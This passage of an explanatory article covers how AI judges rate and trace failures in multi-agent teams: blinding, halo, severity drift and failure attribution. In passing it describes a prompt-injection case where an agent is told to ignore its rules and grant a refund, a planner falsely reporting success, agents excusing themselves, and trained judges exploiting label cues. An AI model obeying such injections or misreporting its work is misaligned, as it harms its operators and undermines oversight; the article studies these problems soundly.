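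They argue that judges should learn to check earlier verdicts against the evidence, since hiding them also prevents some corrections. Until judges can do this reliably, hiding verdicts seems the better choice for routine ratings. Only about a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation, so the company would lose fewer sound corrections than the 30 per cent suggests. If the company wants to consider an agent's record, it can average the old and new scores itself after the judge has finished.

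### What to hide from the rater

Removing names can change decisions. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top institutions. Software can hide identities in a trace by replacing each agent's name and title with a letter and deleting the model's name and any earlier scores. If human overseers rate many jobs, the letters should change from job to job so that "Agent B" doesn't build up a reputation. The company can keep a record of which letter stood for which agent and add up each agent's scores later.

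The trace should name either every agent or none. In the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, judges ranked work from an "unknown" source below work labelled as human or AI. Popov also found that documents with no named source often scored lower than those with one. If the trace named the planner but left the reviewer anonymous, the missing label could lower the reviewer's score.

Blinding works less well when a judge can tell from the text who wrote it. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study after the researchers had removed the names, probably because it had seen earlier versions or news coverage during training. Agents' messages are unlikely to be widely known, but models have habits of wording and rhythm, and Popov points out that these are harder to remove than a filename.

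Having another model rewrite every message in a uniform style might repair a confusing instruction or blur a precise warning, and the judge would then be rating the rewriter's work. It makes more sense to test how well the blinding works. Howell and colleagues altered titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name the authors. The invoice company could ask its judge to guess which agent wrote each message. With three agents, random guessing would be right a third of the time. If the judge is right far more often, it can still tell the agents apart with their names hidden.

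Sometimes the judge needs to know the agents' roles. An agent that writes no code has failed completely if it is the coder, but has done nothing wrong if it is the reviewer. If the reviewer approves a program without testing it, the judge has to know whether testing was the reviewer's job. In the TraceElephant tests, the model found the faulty component less often when it had no description of the agent system.

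The company can describe an agent's duties without giving it a title. From the sentence "Agent C had to test the program before delivery", the judge learns what to expect, while "Agent C is the chief quality architect" mostly adds status. For work that makes sense by itself, such as a function or a test, the judge can score the quality before it learns who was responsible for what. It can then read the duties and decide whether each agent carried them out. If the planner happens to spot the currency fault, its message gets the same quality score the reviewer's would have, and the reviewer still loses marks for missing a fault it had to look for.

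## Scoring several qualities at once

From a single score, the company can learn that the coder did badly, but not what to change, so raters often score several qualities separately. In *Mimosa Framework* (2026), which describes a system of agents for scientific research, an AI judge scores each team run on four criteria, including how well the agents passed data to one another and how plausible their answer was. The invoice company might ask its judge to score each agent on accuracy, cooperation and initiative. If the coder scores well on accuracy but badly on cooperation, an engineer can change how it answers the reviewer and leave the rest alone. But the scores are only useful for this if the judge distinguishes between the three qualities.

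### Halo in human ratings

The psychologist Edward Thorndike reported in 1920 that people find it hard to score several qualities at once. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated at .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. A cadet's build is a poor guide to his intelligence, so the judge's general opinion of each cadet probably influenced all the scores. Thorndike called this influence a halo.

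Correlated scores may reflect workers who are good at several things rather than an error by the rater. A coder that tests its work carefully will probably make fewer mistakes and also give the reviewer more useful answers. Psychologists call such real links *true halo*, as opposed to halo error. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found that the amount of one didn't predict the amount of the other.

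Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, used 90 years of studies to try to separate halo from real correlations between qualities. After they corrected for halo and three other kinds of measurement error, a general factor still accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in performance. So people who do one part of a job well tend to do the other parts well, but raters exaggerate this. Halo inflated the correlations between qualities by 33 per cent when one supervisor gave all the scores and by 63 per cent when one peer did. If accuracy and cooperation really correlated at .50, halo of that size would raise the correlation to about .67 in a supervisor's ratings and .82 in a peer's.

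Some psychologists doubt that anyone can reliably separate true halo from illusory halo. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) argued that halo measures mix the two, and suggested a moratorium on using them as outcomes in applied research. Pooling more studies doesn't fully solve the problem, because a mistaken impression that many colleagues share can look like a real link between qualities.

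Halo also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of the rater. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that it was moderately stable when raters saw the same people doing the same things. When the behaviour changed, the stability coefficient was only .20, and when the people changed as well, it was .18. A company that measures a judge's halo on one kind of job shouldn't expect the same figure on another.

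### Isolating halo with a model

To look for halo, researchers first estimate the score a judge would be expected to give without it. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, does this from the quality of the work, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − α_j − δ_d − τ_k.

P_k is the probability that judge j gives work n a score of k on quality d, and P_{k−1} is the probability of the next lower score. θ_n is the overall quality of the work, α_j is the judge's severity and δ_d is how hard it is to score well on that quality. τ_k is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k, so the steps on the scale don't have to be equal.

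Suppose the coder's work has θ = 2, cooperation has δ = 0.5 and the step from 3 to 4 has τ = 1. For a judge with severity 0.5, the right-hand side is 0, so a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. For a judge with severity 1.5, it is −1, so if the judge gives either a 3 or a 4, the chance that it is a 4 is only 27 per cent.

The model's probabilities give an expected score for each quality, and the residual is the actual score minus the expected score. If a judge gives the coder 4 for all three qualities and the expected scores are 3.6, 3.1 and 2.9, the residuals are +0.4, +0.9 and +1.1. *Residual halo* is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different qualities over many pieces of work. It is high when a judge who is unusually generous about an agent's accuracy also tends to be unusually generous about its cooperation.

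This measure can miss halo or report it where there is none. If good writing leads every judge to overrate a report, the model attributes the high scores to better work and detects no halo. It also counts a judge's high scores as halo when that judge is the only one to notice that the work is good. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* made a related objection to an earlier method, which subtracted an overall evaluation from each score and so removed some true differences between workers.

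### An audit of twelve AI judges

Sunkavalli used the model to audit twelve AI judges from four providers, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the scores. The judges scored 2,377 essays: 1,400 in English and 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each judge scored the Portuguese essays on five competencies, worth up to 200 points each, and gave all five scores for an essay in one call, without explaining them. The table shows results for six of the judges.

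| Judge | Average score compared with human scores (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | .16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .20 |

The first and last rows show the two ends of the 219-point spread in severity. A company that chose its judge by correlation alone would not know how severe the judge was, because taking the same number of points off every essay doesn't change the correlation. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1 per cent of the score range, compared with a spread of 15 to 33 per cent among the AI judges.

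Residual halo averaged .264 across the twelve judges and ranged from .15 to .49. At that average, a judge's residual on one competency accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in its residual on another.

Sunkavalli had planned to compare the AI judges' residual halo with that of trained human raters, which averaged .148 on two sets of English essays. The AI judges exceeded that by .116, just over the margin of .10 set in advance, but they had scored Portuguese essays on different criteria. In a follow-up, the AI judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and Sunkavalli fitted one model per set to all the raters. This time the AI judges' median halo was lower than that of the human raters. It was .19 on one set, where the two human raters had .36 and .47, and .37 on the other, where the human raters had .53 and .59. No AI judge exceeded the higher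 of the two human figures on either set.

This doesn't establish that AI judges have less halo than people. The human raters' figures were between .00 and .26 when the model included only people, and they rose when it also included the AI judges, although the people's scores hadn't changed. This is probably because eleven AI judges outweigh two people in determining θ, so whatever the people see differently ends up in the people's residuals. Sunkavalli regards the question as open. There is no credible evidence that these judges have more halo than trained people, and the follow-up wasn't part of the original plan.

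### Correcting a judge's severity

Severity is easier to correct. The company can have people and the judge score the same work, then subtract the average difference from the judge's later scores. Sunkavalli tested this using essays with known human scores. Without correction, the judges' typical error on other essays was 191 points. It fell to 167 when the correction was based on 10 scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Also adjusting for how widely each judge spread its scores reduced the error to 154.

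Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about particular essays. This error matters most near a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, the most severe of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. If the company drops any agent that scores below 50, it will still need a person to check the close cases after correcting the judge.

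Subtracting one number also assumes that a judge is equally severe on good and bad work. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest. Some of that difference is a statistical artefact, because the essays people scored highest include some they scored too high by chance. A check that avoids this problem found the same compression of scores on two of the four English sets, no compression on one, and the opposite on the last.

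A correction also stops being valid when the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all of them. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The smallest change was a fall of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus. If the invoice company changed its judge between two quarters, it could easily think its agents had got much worse. Having both versions score the same 20 anchor essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the smallest change would take about 100 essays.

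### How one criterion changes the score on another

Correcting severity doesn't separate the qualities. The most direct remedy for halo is to ask about each quality in a separate call, so the judge doesn't see its other scores. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays. Their median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six showed a decrease. This test also wasn't in the original plan.

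Scores in one call can also affect each other in ways other than halo. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studied *rubric interference*, any change in the verdict on one criterion caused by having other criteria in the same call. One of its tests used medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on a criterion in joint and separate calls 89 per cent of the time, but all its verdicts matched for only 36 per cent of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, because the models' verdicts stayed the same at least 98 per cent of the time when the researchers repeated a call.

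The gap between joint and separate scores grew with the number of criteria. On scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate ones by 0.20 points on average with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Even with three criteria, on a test scored from 1 to 5, all three joint scores matched the separate ones for only 41 per cent of answers.

Interference can also push scores apart. In one example, a model scored an answer 3 out of 5 on both comprehension and factuality in separate calls, but 4 on comprehension and 2 on factuality in a joint call. A company that checked only for halo would miss this, since halo pulls scores together.

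The order of the criteria matters too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) listed the same criteria in different orders when judges scored stories and summaries. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the average score depended significantly on the criterion's place in the list. If the company scores all the criteria in one call, it should vary their order so that cooperation, for example, doesn't always come last.

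All this makes separate calls look better, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers on five criteria, and measured agreement with human verdicts on a scale from 0 to 100. Separate calls lowered agreement by 0.2 points on average, and by 3.0 points when the judges had to give reasons first. The researchers had chosen their prompts by how well they worked in joint calls, which may have favoured those calls, and the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

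The interference experiments support the same conclusion. On the medical conversations, the two larger Qwen3 models agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts slightly more often when they judged the criteria separately than when they judged them together, but Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B agreed less often when judging separately. Seeing related criteria together may sometimes help a judge understand each one.

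The same paper describes training models to give the same verdicts in a joint call as they would give separately. For Qwen3-8B, the share of scientific answers on which every score matched rose from 22 to 59 per cent. But more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. On the medical conversations, the model's joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's 73 per cent of the time after training, down from 77 per cent.

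### Three scores for the invoice team

Suppose the coder's program works the first time, but the coder ignores two questions from the reviewer. A judge that scores everything in one call may give the coder 5 for accuracy and then 4 for cooperation, although the ignored questions deserve a 2. The coder's total would be only a little too high, which might not matter if the company just wants to know which agents to keep. But an engineer who wants to improve the team would miss the coder's poor cooperation.

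Separate calls cost more because the judge rereads the trace each time. Suppose the trace is 20,000 tokens long (a token is about three quarters of an English word) and the judge writes 100 tokens for each of the nine scores. The table uses invented prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The last column assumes the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has just processed, as some do.

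| Arrangement | Calls | Full price | Discount on repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents and qualities together | 1 | $0.049 | $0.049 |
| One call per quality | 3 | $0.129 | $0.057 |
| One call per agent and quality | 9 | $0.369 | $0.081 |

To get the discount, the company usually has to put the trace at the start of each prompt and the question at the end, so that the repeated part is identical. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also found that judging one criterion at a time increased costs far less than the number of calls. The savings would be smaller if the judge reasoned at length before every score.

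If the company acts on the separate scores, a separate call for each quality is a sensible starting point. If it uses only the total, one call for all the qualities is probably enough. Asking the judge for reasons won't settle which scores to trust. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, when a judge's verdict disagreed with people's, readers could work out the judge's verdict from 87 per cent of its explanations, so the explanations mostly supported the judge's mistake.

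The company also has to define the qualities. *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions* found that human supervisors and peers agreed on what quality, effort and productivity meant, but not on what interpersonal competence meant. Judges probably also differ on what "cooperation" means. A specific criterion, such as "answered every question from another agent before delivering the program", leaves much less room for a general impression to affect the score. The definition of initiative also needs a limit, or a judge may reward a coder for changing files nobody asked it to change.

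Accuracy may need the most human checking. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model separately to the scores that eight people and 17 small open models gave 1,600 news summaries. They called a score hard to judge if the raters' residuals were larger than the median for their group. Consistency with the source was hard to judge in 75 per cent of cases for the AI judges and 51 per cent for people, while coherence was hard in 35 per cent of cases for the AI judges and 57 per cent for people. Large residuals show disagreement rather than error, but they suggest that a company shouldn't assume a judge is equally dependable on every quality.

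### From essays to traces

A judge scoring a single author's essay can look for every quality in the same few paragraphs. In a trace, the evidence for the coder's accuracy may be in its test results and the evidence for its cooperation in a message 30 steps earlier. This separation could reduce the halo effect by giving the judge different evidence for each quality, or increase it if the judge loses track of a long record and falls back on a general impression.

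In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two AI judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 2,070 agent runs. When each judge's scores were averaged for each combination of model and settings, the two sets of averages correlated at .95 or higher on all three measures. Gemini was more generous than Qwen on one measure and more severe on another, where its average was 0.134 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. The simple Rasch formula gives each judge a single severity for all qualities, so it would miss this reversal. The judges scored whole runs, so the results don't show how severely a judge would score each member of a team.

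A correction measured on essays is unlikely to be the right size for the company's traces. Even on the same Portuguese essays, asking Sunkavalli's judges for one overall score instead of five changed their severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. The company should have people score a sample of its own traces, using the same questions it gives the judge.

Scoring the same work repeatedly isn't enough to test for a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression shapes its score on each quality. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), AI judges scored agents' traces several times on qualities such as efficiency and choice of tools, and most of the scores were highly consistent. A halo effect would also produce consistent scores if the overall impression stayed the same each time.

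To show that the halo results transfer, researchers would have to find halo in scores of individual agents, then show that separate calls reduce it and bring the scores closer to those of people who know the job. Edited traces would test for halo more cleanly than residuals, because they don't require a model to separate true halo from error. The company could take a trace in which the coder answers the reviewer's questions and make a copy in which it ignores them, leaving the program and test results unchanged. The cooperation score should fall. If the accuracy score also falls, over enough traces to rule out chance, cooperation is affecting how the judge scores accuracy.

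## Tracing a failure to one agent with an AI judge

When the invoice program fails, the company needs to know which agent caused the failure and at which step, so that an engineer can repair it. Scores for accuracy or cooperation don't provide this information. Researchers call identifying the agent and step "failure attribution," and they often use an AI judge to do it.

### The earliest decisive mistake

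Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task the definition that much later work has adopted. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t of a failed run τ. Keep everything before that step, replace the mistake with a correct action and adjust the later steps to fit. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The mistake is *decisive* if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with the mistake at t corrected) = 0.

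If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the judge has to name the earliest. When the reviewer misses the coder's currency fault, both have made a decisive mistake, so the judge should name the coder and the step where it wrote the matching routine.

An AI judge can identify the agent that caused a failure more easily than the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong one of its messages and still name the right agent.

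Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems for a dataset called Who&When, which three experts spent about 84 hours labelling. The researchers then tested several ways of using GPT-4o as the judge. It named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole trace at once, and the right step in 14.2 per cent when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake. Neither method did well at both tasks. With the whole trace, GPT-4o named the right step in only about 9 per cent of cases, and on runs of ten steps or fewer it did worse than random guessing.

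### Results in late 2026

Judges have improved a great deal since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes a method that starts from the team's final answer and works back through assignments and repeated details, such as a number that appears in two agents' messages. The judge reads these linked steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has a model called Jev check how each agent used the information it received. Jev gives a probability for each of several fixed answers rather than writing text.

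The table below shows some of the best results. LongRCA contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps each. In Who&When Pro, researchers planted a mistake in each run, and its row covers 811 runs of one system, Magentic-One.

| Failures | Method and model | Judge knew the correct result | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 70% | 46% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 66% | 47% |
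| Who&When | BLADE, Jev | No | 64% | 47% |
| Who&When Pro (Magentic-One) | BLADE, Jev | No | 84% | 81% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | No | 52% | 24% |

Better models and better methods have both improved accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28 per cent of the faulty steps in Who&When when it read each whole trace at once, compared with about 10 per cent for GPT-4o under similar conditions in 2025. CoLFA added another 18 points. Failures in long runs are still hard to trace. On LongRCA, the score rose only to 36 per cent even when any answer within five steps of the right one was accepted.

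The 81 per cent is a poor guide to what a company should expect, because its agents' mistakes won't be planted. Who&When also includes Magentic-One runs whose failures weren't planted, and on those BLADE found only 31 per cent of the steps. Run length explains some of the gap, since BLADE's accuracy also fell to 56 per cent on planted failures with more than seven agent steps. Planted mistakes can also leave clues. Guo and colleagues had to delete part of the logs before testing, because in 636 of the 811 runs a record of the orchestrator's instructions revealed the planted step.

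### Where a mistake arises and where it shows

The visible harm often comes after the decision that caused it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. A judge that blames the step where the refund was issued has picked the step that carried out the bad decision instead of the decision itself.

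In a team, other agents may also pass the mistake along. Guo and colleagues describe a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong town ended up in the final answer. A judge that sees "Quincy" in several messages has to work out which agent introduced it.

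BLADE looks for the moment when an agent misreads a correct source or adopts an unverified claim. In the planted Magentic-One failures, a decision that Jev flagged in this way was the decisive step in 59.5 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent for decisions without a flag. On Who&When, the figures were 11.9 and 5.2 per cent. Agents in ordinary failures seem to make many mistakes that other agents repair or that do no harm, so finding a mistake is not enough to explain the failure.

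### Failures with several causes

Some failures have no single decisive step. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from the interactions between agents. Suppose the invoice planner asks for a check of "recent invoices". The coder takes this to mean the last 30 days, and the reviewer tests the program on last week's invoices. Each choice is reasonable, but the program misses a duplicate from six weeks ago. A clearer instruction, a wider search or a better test would each have prevented this. A judge that must name one agent will still do so, and its answer will look as definite as it would for a plain programming mistake.

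A program can also have two faults, such as ignoring currencies and misreading dates. If the agents repeat one mistake after someone corrects the other, correcting either one alone won't make the job succeed. The definition used for Who&When avoids this problem by adjusting the later steps as well, but it then attributes the whole failure to the earliest mistake, even though there were two causes.

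*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the type of error before the agents responsible. A model reads the whole trace and decides whether the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves open each type of error, such as an agent departing from the task's requirements. It then names the agents responsible for the confirmed errors only, and it can name more than one. This worked better than examining the agents one by one, especially for errors that showed only across several agents' messages. For the "recent invoices" failure, an answer such as "the agents used three different date ranges" would help an engineer more than a single agent's name.

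### When experts disagree

Researchers score judges against labels written by people, who don't always agree on what went wrong. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16 per cent, two marked 28 per cent and only one marked 56 per cent.

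Some of this disagreement is about what the team should have done. One expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another may accept them starting with code. But some of it may arise only because some experts are stricter than others. An expert who marks many steps will make many marks that nobody else shares, so the 56 per cent doesn't mean that experts would blame different agents in most failures. The Who&When experts had to choose one mistake per run, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their choices before they discussed them.

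The same paper argues that judges looked weak in earlier tests largely because those tests allowed only one right answer. The researchers asked each judge three times, ranked the steps by how often it chose them and compared this ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on longer ones, while a random ranking scored 0.31 and 0.13. Judges did much better than chance, but this measure gives credit for partly right answers, so it can't show how much of the earlier weakness came from allowing only one right answer. Judges struggled with long runs on both kinds of test.

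Asking different models helped more than asking one model repeatedly. A combination of GPT-5.1, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each asked once, scored 0.82 on short runs and 0.49 on longer ones.

The team's own agents can also judge a failure as a panel. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) had each agent assess the run and then vote privately on who was at fault. The combined vote beat a single judge in all nine pairings of model and benchmark, even though agents tend to excuse themselves. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they often ended up blaming the same wrong agent, and letting them question each other didn't correct this.

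### What a high score can hide

A judge can also score well without tracing the failure, by relying on surface cues that happen to predict the label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) proposes four tests of whether a score comes from such cues or from checking a suspicious step against the rest of the run, and applies them to three collections of failures.

Xu and Gao use a test they call *input restriction*, in which a simple program tries to predict the label from only part of the trace. They trained a classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. They used 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent called ALFAgent played a text game. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. The classifier couldn't compare the two steps, yet it picked the faulty step in all 311 runs, while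 GPT-4.1 did so in 58.8 per cent. On 3,276 runs from another system, the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time.

The ALFAgent runs had an even simpler cue, because the method of planting mistakes left the agent's written reasoning blank after the faulty step. Choosing the last step with any written reasoning, regardless of its content, gave the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs.

A cue may exist without a judge relying on it, so Xu and Gao also tested for *cue following* by moving the cue and leaving the mistake where it was. They trained two small models on the labels, twice each, and then had another model write plausible reasoning for the blank steps.

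| Judge | Right step in the original runs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

The trained models had learned to look for the place where the reasoning stopped. The new text can't explain most of their losses, because Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points from the same change before training. By contrast, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 together had given 361 correct answers at the step where the reasoning stopped, and none of these moved to the new stopping point. Rewording the faulty step made no clear difference to either model.

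*Residual accuracy* is a judge's accuracy on the runs that the simple program gets wrong. Xu and Gao measured it on AFTraj, a collection of 163 planted and natural failures. A classifier that read one message at a time and GPT-4.1, which read everything so far, were each right on 82. If G is the share of runs that only the judge gets right and L the share that only the classifier gets right, then

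judge's accuracy − classifier's accuracy = G − L.

Here both shares were 46 out of 163. GPT-4.1 was right on 57 per cent of the failures that the classifier missed, so it was doing something the classifier couldn't.

The *aggregation* test checks whether a comparison holds under a different mix of failures or a different scoring rule. On AFTraj, the classifier scored 66 per cent on planted failures against GPT-4.1's 48, but only 20 per cent on natural ones against GPT-4.1's 55. They tied overall only because about two thirds of the failures were planted. Task type may explain part of the difference between planted and natural failures, since all the coding failures were planted.

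The scoring rule mattered on Aegis, a collection in which judges name every agent at fault. Its usual measure, micro-F1, combines precision P, the share of blamed agents that are guilty, with recall R, the share of guilty agents that get blamed:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If only the invoice coder is at fault and a judge blames all three agents, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and the F1 score is still 0.5. On Aegis, a rule that blamed every agent scored 49.2 per cent, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 per cent and the rule scored 1.5.

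These results cast more doubt on the benchmarks than on ordinary judges. A high score on planted failures is weak evidence that a judge can trace a failure, and a company should compare that score with what a simple rule would get on the same runs. The judges that hadn't trained on the labels weren't using the shortcut, but this doesn't show that they compare steps properly. Their scores fell by 42 to 46 points when the researchers removed all the written reasoning, so they depend heavily on what agents write about their own decisions. Xu and Gao also can't rule out that some planted mistakes are obvious from the faulty step alone, which would make the classifier's success less suspicious.

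Training a judge on a company's own failures carries a similar risk. If the overseer always stops a job on noticing a mistake, the mistake will usually be near the end of the saved trace. A judge trained on these traces could learn to blame whatever comes last.

### Whom judges blame by mistake

Experiments give a mixed picture of whether AI judges tend to blame agents too late in the run. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes judges as often confusing symptoms with causes, which would mean that they do. If judges always erred in this direction, they would be easy to correct.

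When the trained judges in Xu and Gao's tests went from a right answer to a wrong one after the researchers added the new reasoning, they always chose a step after the real mistake, usually near the end. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that GPT-4o tended to choose a step before the labelled one in failures where an agent left out something it should have done. The labels usually marked the point where the agent gave up, so always choosing the last step was right in 67 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the data, and GPT-4o did worse than that. Some of its earlier choices may have been reasonable, since a bad plan can lead an agent to give up much later.

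The way a judge reads the trace also affects which agent it blames. A judge that stops at the first apparent mistake misses any later ones, so it could blame the planner for a harmless early slip and overlook the coder's serious fault.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often their judges blamed each agent across all the Magentic-One failures in Who&When. The web-browsing agent had made the most decisive mistakes, and the judges blamed it most often under all three ways of reading the trace. This is encouraging for a company that wants to know which agent needs the most work, because some wrong verdicts on single runs may cancel out over many. However, a judge could get the same result by blaming whichever agent was busiest. The prediction that judges blame active agents too much still needs a direct test. The company could add harmless progress messages from the coder to a set of failed traces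 and check whether the judge blames the coder more often.

### Replaying the failed run

The company can use replay to check a judge's answer. For the currency fault, it would work like this:

1. Restore all files and messages to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace the agent's action with a better one and let the same team finish the job. Do this 20 times.
3. Restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action and let the team finish another 20 times.
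4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

Repeating the original action matters because the team might succeed on a second try without any help. If a′ is the new action at step t and a the original one, the effect of the repair is

success rate after a′ − success rate after a.

The table gives invented results for the invoice team.

| Step | Change | Success after change | Success with original action | Difference |
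|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's instruction | Tell the coder to compare currencies | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 | +55 points |
| Coder's routine | Compare currencies | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | +70 points |
| Reviewer's approval | Report the currency fault | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | +75 points |
| Planner's report | Admit that the program may fail | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 points |

Three different repairs work. Repairing the reviewer's action has the largest effect, but this doesn't show that the reviewer caused the fault. By that point the team has few chances left to notice the problem unaided, so the success rate with the original action is very low. The differences also have standard errors of about 10 to 13 points, so 20 runs are too few to establish which repair is best. The planner's final report can't change the program, although a false report is a separate fault that this measure misses.

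*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used the same comparison to test 13 current models as judges. The failed runs came from a single agent doing office work for a simulated online shop, so the results concern blaming steps rather than dividing blame within a team. Each judge read a failed run and chose one step and one replacement action. The agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from the original one.

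Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by an average of 51 percentage points over 62 failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32 points, but reached 47 when it reasoned for longer. The study was too small to reliably distinguish any two of the 13 models. Repeating the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 28 per cent of the time, so without this comparison the judges would have received a lot of undeserved credit.

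GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it could blame any step, but by only 28 when it had to blame the last one. Replay therefore removes much of the advantage that always blaming the last step has on some labelled collections.

Small differences in the diagnosis could greatly affect how often the agent succeeded. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine judges chose that step and rewrote the email. With each rewrite, the agent succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the step just before and changed the amount of a refund. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five runs with the original amount.

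### An effective repair and the original cause

Canale and Soulis caution that their score doesn't identify the origin of a failure. An agent might skip reading the refund policy at step 5 and pay the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment may lead to success, so both count as good answers. An engineer who wants to stop the agent from skipping the policy needs to know about step 5, while someone trying to fix this one job may be better off changing step 40.

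There were five failures that none of the 13 judges could repair. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, so that no single change is enough. The agent whose step the judge changed may therefore have made a real mistake even if the repair fails, because another mistake can still make the task fail.

Shah's Causal Agent Replay has the same agent decide again many times at the chosen step and measures how often the run still fails. This tests whether the failure depended on that decision, without anyone having to know the right one or supply a better action. But every later step is also rerun, so an irrelevant early step can look important simply because the agent that made the real mistake gets another chance.

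Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still makes a detectable difference. Suppose the invoice coder ignores currencies in 30 per cent of runs, and the reviewer misses the fault in 30 per cent of the runs where it occurs. In the failed run, both happened. If the coder decides again and the run continues from there, the chance of failure falls from 100 to 9 per cent. If only the reviewer decides again, it falls to 30 per cent. The planner's later report cannot change the program, so Shah's rule assigns the failure to the reviewer, whereas the Who&When definition assigns it to the coder.

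When two mistakes cause a failure only together, Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value. Let v be the chance of failure when the agents in brackets keep their original mistakes and the others decide again. The coder's share is

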